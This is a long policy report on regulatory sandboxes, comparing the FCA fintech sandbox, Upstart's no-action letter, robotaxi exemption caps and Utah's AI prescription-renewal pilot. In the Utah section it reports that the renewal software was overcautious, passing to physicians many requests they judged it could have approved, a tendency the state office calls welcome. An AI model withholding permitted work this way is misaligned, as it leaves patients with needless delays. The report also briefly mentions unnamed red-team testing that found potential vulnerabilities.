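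That figure is somewhat uncertain because the firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters, and with so many zeros, a percentage increase depends partly on how the economists handle them. The effect remained positive when they tried several other methods, so its direction is more certain than its size.

A bigger worry is that the FCA admits firms when they are ready to test, which may also be when they would start looking for investors. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were raising more money just before they entered, and entry dates were mostly unrelated to the firms' visible characteristics. These findings ease the worry, but they can't rule out that a change inside the firm, such as finishing a product, led it to apply and to seek money at about the same time. Cornelli and colleagues themselves warn that entry is not random.

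About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the matched firms. This evidence is weaker because survival cannot be compared before and after entry, and because the FCA asks applicants to show that they have the resources and partners for a test. Such firms were probably more likely to survive anyway. The sandbox firms also received more patents after entry, although the numbers were small.

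The FCA's 2019 evaluation reported that its innovation programme shortened authorisation by about 40%. This helps start-ups that are spending investors' money while they wait, though firms that have had months of help presumably submit better applications.

### A signal to investors is not a gain in safety

Suppose two lenders offer identical loans and the FCA admits one of them to its sandbox. Investors may conclude that this lender understands the rules and that the regulator sees no serious objection to its product, and so give it more money. The extra money makes it more likely to survive, but borrowers get the same loan from either lender.

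Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The increase in funding was largest for young firms and mostly disappeared for older ones. It was also larger among foreign investors and those who had never backed the firm. Investors know least in these cases, so they learn most from a regulator's decision. Funding was already significantly higher in the first quarter after entry, when a six-month test would normally still have been under way, so some investors must have committed money before they could see the results. Firms seem to understand this too, since Deloitte (2018) found that greater credibility in the market was one of their top reasons for applying.

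Cornelli and colleagues accept that admission may work as a stamp of approval, but they think the sandbox also gave investors better information and cut the cost of understanding the rules. One piece of evidence is that firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained only about half as much. They may well be right, but lower legal costs and better-informed investors are also benefits to the firm, and they don't show that its product became safer.

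The sandbox could still have made products safer. The advisers who checked the software's recommendations probably caught some bad advice. About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business model significantly before launching, although they may have done so to make more money. To show a gain in safety, researchers would have to count harms, such as unsuitable advice, lost transfers or complaints per thousand customers, and compare sandbox firms with similar firms outside.

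Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how customers of sandbox firms fared against customers of similar firms outside the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. The FCA reported in 2017 that every sandbox test had followed its standard safeguards, but it gave no figures for complaints or losses. In 2019 it planned to collect more information so that it could compare the firms it supported with similar ones that it didn't.

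Some individual tests had encouraging results. One firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa, always in less than an hour, and its best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. In another test, a large firm's customers let a small company's software analyse their spending and suggest what they could save, and they saved significantly more than a control group. But the FCA chose which tests to describe, and people who agree to try a savings tool may be keener to save than people who don't.

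### Upstart's no-action letter

The best-known American example does include figures for customers. Upstart arranges personal loans and uses machine learning to decide who gets one and at what price. Its model considers information such as education and work history as well as credit records. This might help people with short credit records, but it might also discriminate against some groups, because education and employment are linked to race.

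In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces federal consumer finance law, sent Upstart its first no-action letter. The Bureau's staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending. The Act still applied to Upstart. In return for the letter, the company agreed to test its model for unfair effects and report the results.

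The Bureau published some of the results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model would have, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower, a cut that would bring a 25% annual rate down to 21%. Applicants with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan. The Bureau said it had seen no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis.

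Upstart ran the comparison itself, using a hypothetical conventional model. The results show how the two models would have treated the same people, but not what those people could have borrowed from other lenders. Approval also benefits only borrowers who can repay.

An outside check was less reassuring. Under a separate agreement with two advocacy groups, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax tested Upstart's lending and reported in 2021 that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. Both findings can be right, because the model had changed since the earlier tests. Still, regulators have good reason not to rely on the company's own tests.

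The letter also can't explain much of the extra lending, because Upstart had been arranging loans for about three years before receiving it. The figures therefore measure the effect of Upstart's model, not of the Bureau's promise. Perhaps the promise reassured the banks that lent through Upstart, but nobody has measured that. The letter's clearer benefit was that it led to the publication of information about a private lending model that outsiders would otherwise not have seen.

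The Bureau issued a second letter in November 2020, to last three years, but it lasted only about 18 months. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the Bureau said it would need time to review them. At Upstart's request, the Bureau terminated the letter that June. Upstart carried on without it, which suggests that by then the company valued the freedom to change its model more than protection from enforcement. Nabil (2024) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Bureau let its whole no-action letter programme expire in September 2022 and did not use what it learned from such letters to adjust the rules for other firms.

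### The case that the public gained little

In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, the law professor Hilary Allen reviewed the first decade of sandbox programmes and found almost no hard evidence that they had improved public welfare. She argues that the studies measure funding and patents, and so show only that the firms do well.

She also doubts that regulators learn much, because the firms in a sandbox are unrepresentative. Firms that designed their products to comply with the law have no reason to apply, nor do firms that claim the law doesn't cover them. A regulator then picks some of the remaining applicants, often without clear criteria. (The FCA does publish its criteria.)

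Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations on financial inclusion, in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. The report concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without testing on real customers, and that advice offices might achieve similar results for less money. This fits the British experience, in which most of the benefit came from advice.

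In Canada, provincial regulators let cryptocurrency trading platforms operate under adapted rules, expecting them to comply fully later. Douglas Sarro, a law professor who studied these arrangements, found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already caused serious harm to consumers. When the permissions ran out, the platforms still couldn't comply, and the regulators extended the exemptions. Cryptocurrency is an unusual industry, but this is one of the few cases in which someone has studied what happened to consumers.

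Allen thinks the case for AI sandboxes is weaker still, because relief from rules makes most sense in an industry that has stopped innovating, whereas AI firms already attract enormous investment. This is a strong point because the best-supported benefit of the British sandbox is easier access to capital. The point applies less to a small firm making, say, software for one kind of hospital, which may struggle to raise money however much investors spend on AI in general. Allen's doubts about whether generative AI is useful are much less convincing now, since they rely on examples from 2024 such as a model that miscounted the letters in a word, but her other arguments don't depend on them.

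The best answer to the complaint that sandbox firms are unrepresentative is that a regulator doesn't always need a typical sample. To learn whether a rule blocks useful products, it has to look at the firms the rule obstructs, and those are the ones that apply. Nabil, who favours sandboxes, argues that watching them closely lets a regulator see how rules affect businesses and consumers and adjust the rules accordingly.

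That works for finding out which rules get in the way. It works less well for deciding whether to relax a rule for everyone, because the regulator has seen only well-prepared firms with a case officer and few customers. Careless firms would get the same freedom without the supervision. Nabil himself says that many American sandboxes have struggled to attract applicants steadily and to turn what they learned into broader reforms. When Allen wrote, for example, Arizona's financial sandbox had one participant and 13 former participants from the previous five years.

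There is also some evidence that sandboxes benefit more than their participants. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that the British sandbox had positive externalities for firms outside it. More competition could eventually lower prices, but evidence of a more active industry does not show that customers have gained.

Allen's critics can fairly say that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of benefit. Gains to consumers are spread thinly over many people and take years to appear. But regulators chose to set up these programmes and were in the best position to collect the data. After ten years, they should be able to report how many sandbox customers complained.

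### The FCA's AI schemes

The FCA has added two schemes for AI. It set up the Supercharged Sandbox with the chipmaker Nvidia to give firms access to powerful computers and rich data sets, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*. The first group took part from 30 September 2025 to 9 January 2026. One participant, the compliance software company FinregE, worked on a language model that answers questions about the FCA's rulebook.

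Despite its name, the scheme is for developing products, not selling them, so firms need no relief from the rules and the scheme can't show how customers fare. The published measures of success are again about firms. The ScaleUp Institute reports that nearly 60% of participants in the Digital Sandbox, an older FCA platform for building prototypes, went on to secure funding, partnerships or something similar.

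The other scheme, AI Live Testing, is closer to the original sandbox because it supports firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The FCA named the first participants, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, in December 2025. No results on how their customers fared have come to light. Banks of this size hardly need the FCA's approval to attract investors, so the scheme will have to bring some other benefit. The most useful would be evidence on whether the AI treated customers well.

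## How much a cap limits harm, and how much it lets a regulator learn

The FCA kept its sandbox tests small so that a bad product would hurt few customers, but small tests reveal little about rare harms. Every cap has this problem, because a regulator wants it to limit the damage from a bad product while still allowing enough use to find out whether the product is bad. Regulators learn about serious errors mainly by watching them happen, so a cap that prevents most of the harm also keeps them from collecting most of the evidence.

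### What lawmakers count

Most NHTSA exemptions limit a manufacturer to selling 2,500 cars a year. For hardship exemptions, *49 USC 30113* instead limits eligibility to manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year of production. Neither limit restricts how far the cars may drive. A private car in the US covers about 11,500 miles a year, while a robotaxi that works most of the day might cover 40,000, so 2,500 robotaxis would drive as many miles as nearly 9,000 private cars.

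The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a cap based on patient numbers. Its humanitarian device exemption lets a company sell a device for a rare condition without the usual proof that it works. The condition must affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, up from "fewer than 4,000" before Congress raised the limit in 2016, according to the FDA's *Humanitarian Use Device (HUD) Designation Program*. The FDA sets the cap by multiplying 8,000 by the number of devices one patient needs in a year, so a treatment that takes two devices has a cap of 16,000. A company can keep selling beyond the cap if it makes no profit for the rest of the year, according to the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption*. This removes the motive to push the device on more people, while patients who need it can still get it. A similar rule would do much less to restrain an AI firm that already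 sells at a loss to win users.

An investigational device exemption covers clinical trials of devices that the FDA has not approved. The law sets no standard number of patients. The company proposes the number of patients and the hospitals, and the FDA can approve part of that enrolment first and hold back the rest until it can answer its questions from the first patients' results. For the earliest trials of a new device, the FDA generally expects fewer than ten initial patients. Patients must consent, and once the company decides that an unexpected harm poses an unreasonable risk, it has five working days to stop.

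Financial regulators limit the number of customers, the amount of money, or both. The FCA agrees the limit with each firm. Arizona's sandbox law allows 10,000 customers, or 17,500 if the firm shows that it has enough capital and proper risk controls. Australia's first sandbox, which opened in 2016, allowed 100 retail clients and a total exposure of A$5 million. In 2020 Australia dropped the client limit but kept the exposure limit. A limit on money comes closest to capping harm, since the customers of a payments firm can hardly lose more than they have put in, whereas the harm a robotaxi can do has no such limit.

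### What a spotless record proves

Suppose each use of a product goes badly wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no bad event in *n* uses is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a spotless record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, at least one bad event would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

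A pilot that renews 250 prescriptions without a serious error therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 3/250, or 1.2%. The software may make no serious errors, or it may make about one in every 84 renewals. At the higher rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would make about 1,200 serious errors. To show that the rate is probably below one in 10,000, the pilot would need 30,000 renewals without a serious error. These figures also depend on someone checking every case well enough to notice an error. If a wrong refill harms a patient three months after the pilot closes, the pilot's records will still list that refill as a success.

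The same arithmetic applies to the legal caps. The last column gives the highest rate of serious harm that would still be consistent with the evidence if a firm used its whole allowance and nothing went wrong.

| Scheme | What the cap counts | Limit | Rate that a spotless record leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car exemption | Vehicles sold | 2,500 in any 12 months | 3 deaths per 100 million miles, after a year at 40,000 miles a car |
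| Humanitarian device exemption | Devices sold at a profit | Enough for 8,000 patients a year | 1 patient in 2,700 |
| Investigational device exemption, earliest trials | Patients enrolled | Usually fewer than 10 at first | About 1 patient in 4, after 10 patients |
| Arizona's financial sandbox | Customers | 10,000 | 1 customer in 3,300 |
| Australia's first financial sandbox | Retail clients and money | 100 clients and A$5 million | 3 clients in 100 |

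A trial of ten patients is enough to reveal a device that usually fails, which is roughly the purpose of the earliest trials. It provides almost no information about a complication that affects one patient in fifty.

### Robotaxis: deaths and injuries

A fleet of 2,500 robotaxis that each drive 40,000 miles a year would cover 100 million miles a year. American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. By the rule of three, the number of miles the fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it beats the average is 3 divided by the death rate. That is about 272 million miles at the 2025 rate and 294 million at the 2026 rate, so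 the fleet needs more miles as human drivers get safer.

So after a year without a death, the regulator would know only that the robotaxis' death rate was probably below 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the current average. If the maker put 2,500 cars on the road at the start of each year of a two-year exemption, the fleet would drive 300 million miles in total, just enough to show that its death rate was probably below that average. A single death would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles.

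The cap protects well against a very dangerous car, but it is a poor way to detect one that is only slightly worse than human drivers. A car twice as deadly as human drivers could easily go unnoticed in the first year, because it would have about a 40% chance of causing no more than one death in 100 million miles, the number human drivers would cause. The regulator would detect a car ten times as deadly within months. Even if the regulator let that car run for the full year, it would kill about ten more people than human drivers would have. If it did 1% of all American driving, it would kill about 3,300 more.

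A robotaxi 80% less deadly than the average driver would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 294 million miles, and so of failing the test.

Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. In 2024, 74 people were injured per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026). At that rate the 3/*n* rule requires only about 4 million miles without an injury, which 2,500 robotaxis would drive in two weeks. The fleet is unlikely to drive that far in city traffic without injuring anyone, but the regulator can instead count the injuries and compare the rate with the average. By the standard calculation, a fleet that injures 20% fewer people than the average needs about 161 million miles for an 80% chance of proving that it is better. The capped fleet would drive that distance in 19 months.

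The 161 million figure comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report that people still cite as proof that nobody can test a driverless car enough. *Driving to Safety* put the required distance without a death at 275 million miles, using the 2013 death rate. Showing a 20% cut in deaths would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a fleet of 100 cars running day and night. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before putting the cars on sale.

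By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which it says is too few to publish a comparison of deaths with human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would need to drive roughly 620 million miles to have a good chance of showing any improvement.

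Waymo now reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a cut of 82%. Its figures imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculated these figures itself, though it publishes the raw data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, separately analyzed crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure varied a lot by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

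These results are consistent with Kalra and Paddock, who said that injury comparisons would become practical once the cars were at least 25% better than people. Waymo's advantage is far larger, so it showed up quickly. The miles also came mostly from a commercial service that grew city by city, not from a test fleet before launch. That resembles Kalra and Paddock's recommendation of pilot studies and rules designed from the start to change with the results.

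A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, questioned the assumption of a 100-car fleet, noting that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but 100,000 cars is 40 times the annual limit on exempted vehicles, and all of them would be on public roads before anyone knew how safe they were.

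A regulator can use injuries as a stand-in for deaths only if software has minor and fatal crashes in about the same proportions as people do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless cars' crashes with a national sample of human drivers' crashes and found a different mix. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half the human share, and single-vehicle crashes were also much less common. Having fewer single-vehicle crashes is probably good, since many people die in cars that leave the road on their own, but the different mix means the human ratio of injuries to deaths may not apply.

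Empty cars also complicate the figures. A robotaxi on its way to a pick-up has no occupants who could be hurt, and Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in crash severity between driverless cars and human drivers to this. Waymo has a good counterargument for its own fleet, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%.

### One fault in every copy

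In December 2023 a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Two human drivers would be very unlikely to make the same mistake one after the other, but both robotaxis ran the same software, which misjudged where the pickup was going. Waymo recalled the software on its whole fleet.

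The 3/*n* rule assumes independent events, which is less safe to assume for software because 2,500 cars running one program share the same weaknesses, unlike 2,500 human drivers. Suppose renewal software mishandles a drug combination that one patient in 1,000 takes. A pilot of 250 patients has a 78% chance of including no such patient. Once 100,000 people use the software, about 100 of them get the same wrong refill, possibly in the same week. More cases of the same kind wouldn't have helped the pilot, but a regulator could have required it to include patients who take unusual combinations without raising the cap. Similarly, Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, so even 271 million miles there provide little evidence about driving in a Buffalo winter.

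Updates break the assumption that the product stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge whether the service has been safe so far, but it doesn't show that the latest release is safe. If a fleet at the cap got new software every month, each version would drive about 8.3 million miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 36 per 100 million miles, about 35 times the national rate. Injury crashes would still be informative, because at the rates Waymo reports, the fleet would have about six a month, compared with 31 for human drivers over the same distance. A release that lost most of that advantage would therefore be detectable fairly quickly.

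A cap on vehicles does not stop a bad update from reaching all of them overnight. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It has since released such updates in stages. A regulator could require staged updates for an exempted fleet by limiting how many cars get a new version in its first days. Freezing the software would be a mistake, because known faults are usually fixed with updates. Zoox updated its cars' software to fix them after one drove into the fire scene.

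Capping the number of copies makes little sense for software that isn't built into a machine. A single installation of a renewal program could serve a whole state, so the cap has to count patients or renewals. For a software agent that sends messages or moves money by itself, even users may be the wrong unit, because one user can set off thousands of actions in a day. A cap on actions, weighted by what each could cost, would work more like Australia's A$5 million limit.

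### Growing in stages, and who measures the gate

The best way to ease the conflict between limiting harm and learning is to raise the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator can use the 3/*n* rule to judge how fast to raise it. After *n* uses with no serious error, the rate of serious errors is probably below 3/*n*. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses, the regulator should therefore expect at most about 3*k* serious errors.

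| Stage | Renewals | Most serious errors to expect, given the stage before | Rate ruled out if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | Unknown, so a physician checks every one | Above 1.2% |
| 2 | 2,500 | About 30 | Above 0.12% |
| 3 | 25,000 | About 30 | Above 0.012% |

Each stage is ten times the size of the one before, but the worst plausible number of errors stays at about 30. A regulator that thinks 30 is too many can double the size each time instead, which lowers the number to about six but takes many more stages. It can also stop a stage at the first serious error. If physicians check the system's output, as in the first phase of Utah's refill pilots, the regulator can learn from an error before it reaches a patient. The FDA also expands in stages when it releases enrolment in parts under an investigational device exemption.

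A gate is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, though, and often the firm does the measuring. The results can mislead even when the firm is honest. Software that makes a serious error in 1% of renewals has only an 8% chance of getting through 250 renewals without one. But if the firm can adjust the software and start again after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in ten tries is 57%, even if none of the adjustments help. The regulator therefore has to count the failed attempts too, and define a serious error in advance.

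A regulator's picture of a crash can depend heavily on who writes the account. Under a standing order from NHTSA, operators of automated vehicles report crashes on a form with fixed fields and a description in their own words. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and judge which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. Among crashes where the fixed fields named a police agency, the model judged 47% not reportable, nearly always because the description never mentioned the police. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the description in only seven. The operators may simply have been brief, and they did fill in the fields, but a regulator who read only the descriptions would have got too favorable a picture.

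Waymo approves each new release under its own safety framework, using criteria that it sets. Its crash record suggests that the framework has worked well, but that record took years and many millions of miles to build, so a regulator can't ask a new firm for a similar one at the first stage of approval.

One substitute is an outside test before the cars reach the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulations and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The result shows that such a test can catch a bad system without exposing the public to it, though a poor score for open-source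 software is not evidence about commercial robotaxis. It is harder to tell whether a system that passes is safe enough for the next stage, because testers can include only the dangers they have thought of.

Even the simplest gate for cars on public roads, a limit on crashes per mile, requires knowing how many miles they have driven. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

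## What data-sharing conditions produce: Utah's AI prescription pilots

Utah requires more data from the companies in its AI sandbox than federal crash rules require from robotaxi operators. Doctronic has to count every renewal request that its software accepts or refuses, so the state can calculate an error rate as well as list the errors. The state also publishes the agreement containing these requirements, but accounts of the first results, from May 2026, gave percentages without the number of cases.

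### What the agreement waives

S.B. 149, a 2024 law, created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's sandbox, called the Learning Laboratory. According to the office, Utah law requires every agreement to specify limits on scope, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and the reports the office will use to audit the company. The office must also report its findings to the legislature in a public document before 30 November each year.

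The office signed its first agreement with ElizaChat, which makes an app that schools could offer teenagers to improve their mental wellness, according to The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement*. Government Technology reports another agreement, with Dentacor, on dental care. Doctronic signed an agreement for a prescription pilot in October 2025, and the pilot went live that December, according to Deseret News (2026). The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

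Schedule A of the agreement lifts the licence requirement and changes how the telehealth law applies. A telehealth provider must normally document a patient's history and symptoms and refer the patient elsewhere when necessary. Doctronic's software counts as meeting those duties if it follows the steps in the company's own proposal, so in effect the company drafted the standard and the state approved it. The relief covers only renewals, so Doctronic's other services, such as its $39 video visits with physicians, remain under ordinary law.

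To renew a prescription, the patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent tests. If the software judges the renewal appropriate, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If anything looks complicated, it passes the case to a physician. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose.

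Before the questions begin, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this. Doctronic may not sell the data or use it for advertising.

The drug list had 192 entries, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford. Some, such as vitamin C and melatonin, are fairly harmless. Most are common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression or contraception. But the list in the signed agreement also included blood thinners, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital.

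Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so Utah doesn't have to prove a breach before it stops a product that turns out to be dangerous.

### Three phases without a pass mark

Schedule B divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. In the third phase, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

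In phase one, the schedule also requires Doctronic to measure how many requests the software approves, how often the physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no required score for any of them.

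The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says publicly that a tool must ordinarily meet a numeric agreement rate before its supervision loosens, and that it will not advance if it misses a benchmark. The office has also made it harder for Doctronic to leave phase one. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before it can move to phase two. This is an improvement, because a clean record on allergy tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners. The original list has about nine classes of drugs, so if the groups match those classes, the software will need more than 2,000 supervised prescriptions before the whole list can advance.

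Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its first term ended in October 2026. It could request an extension of up to 12 months, which the office says is not automatic and requires its decision. On 9 October, two weeks before the term ended, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's four AI prescribing pilots. No decision on an extension or move to phase two has come to light.

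### The first results

In May 2026, the state released figures for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases.

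Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72. The first physician approved about 65 of these and queried about seven. The software handed over the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. In the data sheet, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

A second physician then reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favors the software because the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. If both physicians had been required to approve, the figure could not have been above 91%.

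Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. Since the pilot was still in a phase that originally covered 250 patients, the sample was probably a few hundred requests at most. If the software had recommended 150 renewals, for example, the true agreement rate could easily be between 86% and 95%.

The office has begun an independent review of the data, but no findings from it have come to light. It has also received a report from outside testers who tried to make the software misbehave. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, the office says that the testers identified potential vulnerabilities, but that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely. It names neither the testers nor the weaknesses. Keeping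 an unfixed weakness secret is sensible, but it means that outsiders have to rely on the office's account of how serious the problems were.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Software can agree with physicians on nearly every renewal request and still be unsafe, because the overall agreement rate depends mostly on easy cases and safety depends on the hard ones. If one request in 200 were dangerous and careful physicians caught every one, software that approved everything would agree with them 99.5% of the time and miss every dangerous case. Doctronic's software clearly doesn't approve everything, since it hands over more than a quarter of requests, but its overall agreement rate has the same limitation.

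The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, or the software never asked, the physician would probably approve the renewal too, and the mistake would count as agreement. A physician who sees the software's recommendation first may lean towards it. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, raised this problem, called automation bias, in a letter to the medical board. It wants evaluators to check whether the software misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

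Utah has tried to supplement the raw agreement rate in two ways. Doctronic rated the medical risk of each disagreement on a published scale, and at the time of the status update none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". The office also compared the software with physicians, and says in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is the right comparison, because software can't be expected to match physicians 99% of the time if two physicians often disagree about the same refill. But it requires two physicians to review the same ordinary cases independently, and the published percentages don't include results from such a review.

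The 91% score also applies to only one version of the software. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, given how often physicians found it overly cautious. This could spare patients needless delays, but the new version would approve cases that the old one handed over, so the score would no longer describe the product. In her commentary, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after a regulator has accepted it and the changed tool gets less scrutiny, TechTarget reports.

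The office said on the status page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. But a physician had approved every renewal, so the lack of reports is evidence about the software and the physician together. Incidents could also go unreported, because Doctronic has to report only the adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient starts bleeding on a renewed blood thinner and goes to a hospital, the agreement doesn't oblige the hospital to tell Doctronic.

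### The medical board asks for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April, saying it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. It argued that each refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board recommended immediate suspension "pending further discussion."

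The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The directors of the division and the AI office noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and added in a footnote that boards may send such letters only through public meetings. They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every refill. They said that several medical professionals had vetted the proposal before launch and that the company had adopted many of their changes. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to review the data and future proposals.

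The state was right that a halt in phase one would have protected few patients, since a physician already reviewed prescriptions before they went to the pharmacy. The board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, and the state didn't say in its reply what agreement rate the pilot would need to reach them. The board has the better case on consultation. Doctronic promised in its proposal to share benchmark results with the state medical board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn, but the office's director didn't explain the safeguards to the board until March, months after the launch.

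On 13 May Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension. It expects physicians who check software all day to be pressured to approve its output quickly, until their review becomes a formality. It asked the state to require records of what the software relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. Doctronic had already promised to log every decision, but an injured patient might have to sue to see the log. In June the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to unsupervised renewals until independent evidence supports it.

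*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* reports that the board was still asking for a halt in early July (Constantin, 2026). By then the office and the board had set up a joint working group that meets regularly and sees new proposals before the office approves them, a chance the board did not have the first time. The office asked the board to help assess about 40 waiting proposals, but the board still can't veto a pilot.

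### Whether the software needs the patient's full record

Critics also objected that the software renews drugs without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received, but not reliably whether their kidneys are failing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, sets out three options. The office could require access to the record or a free telehealth appointment, require Doctronic to recommend these and ask patients who decline for their reasons, or change nothing.

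The office chose the second option. It argued that human prescribers often lack the full record too. Telehealth services renew prescriptions for patients they don't know, busy clinics approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict requirement might exclude some of the people who would benefit most.

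The memo is unusually candid for a regulator's defense of its own pilot. The office concedes that an emergency doctor can examine the patient while the software can't, and that records matter most for long-term illness. But part of its reasoning is inconsistent. It argues that a strict requirement would add little safety because the list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet earlier in the memo it names metformin and statins, both on the list, as drugs for which laboratory results are useful. It then proposes that patients on blood thinners have current laboratory values on file before each refill.

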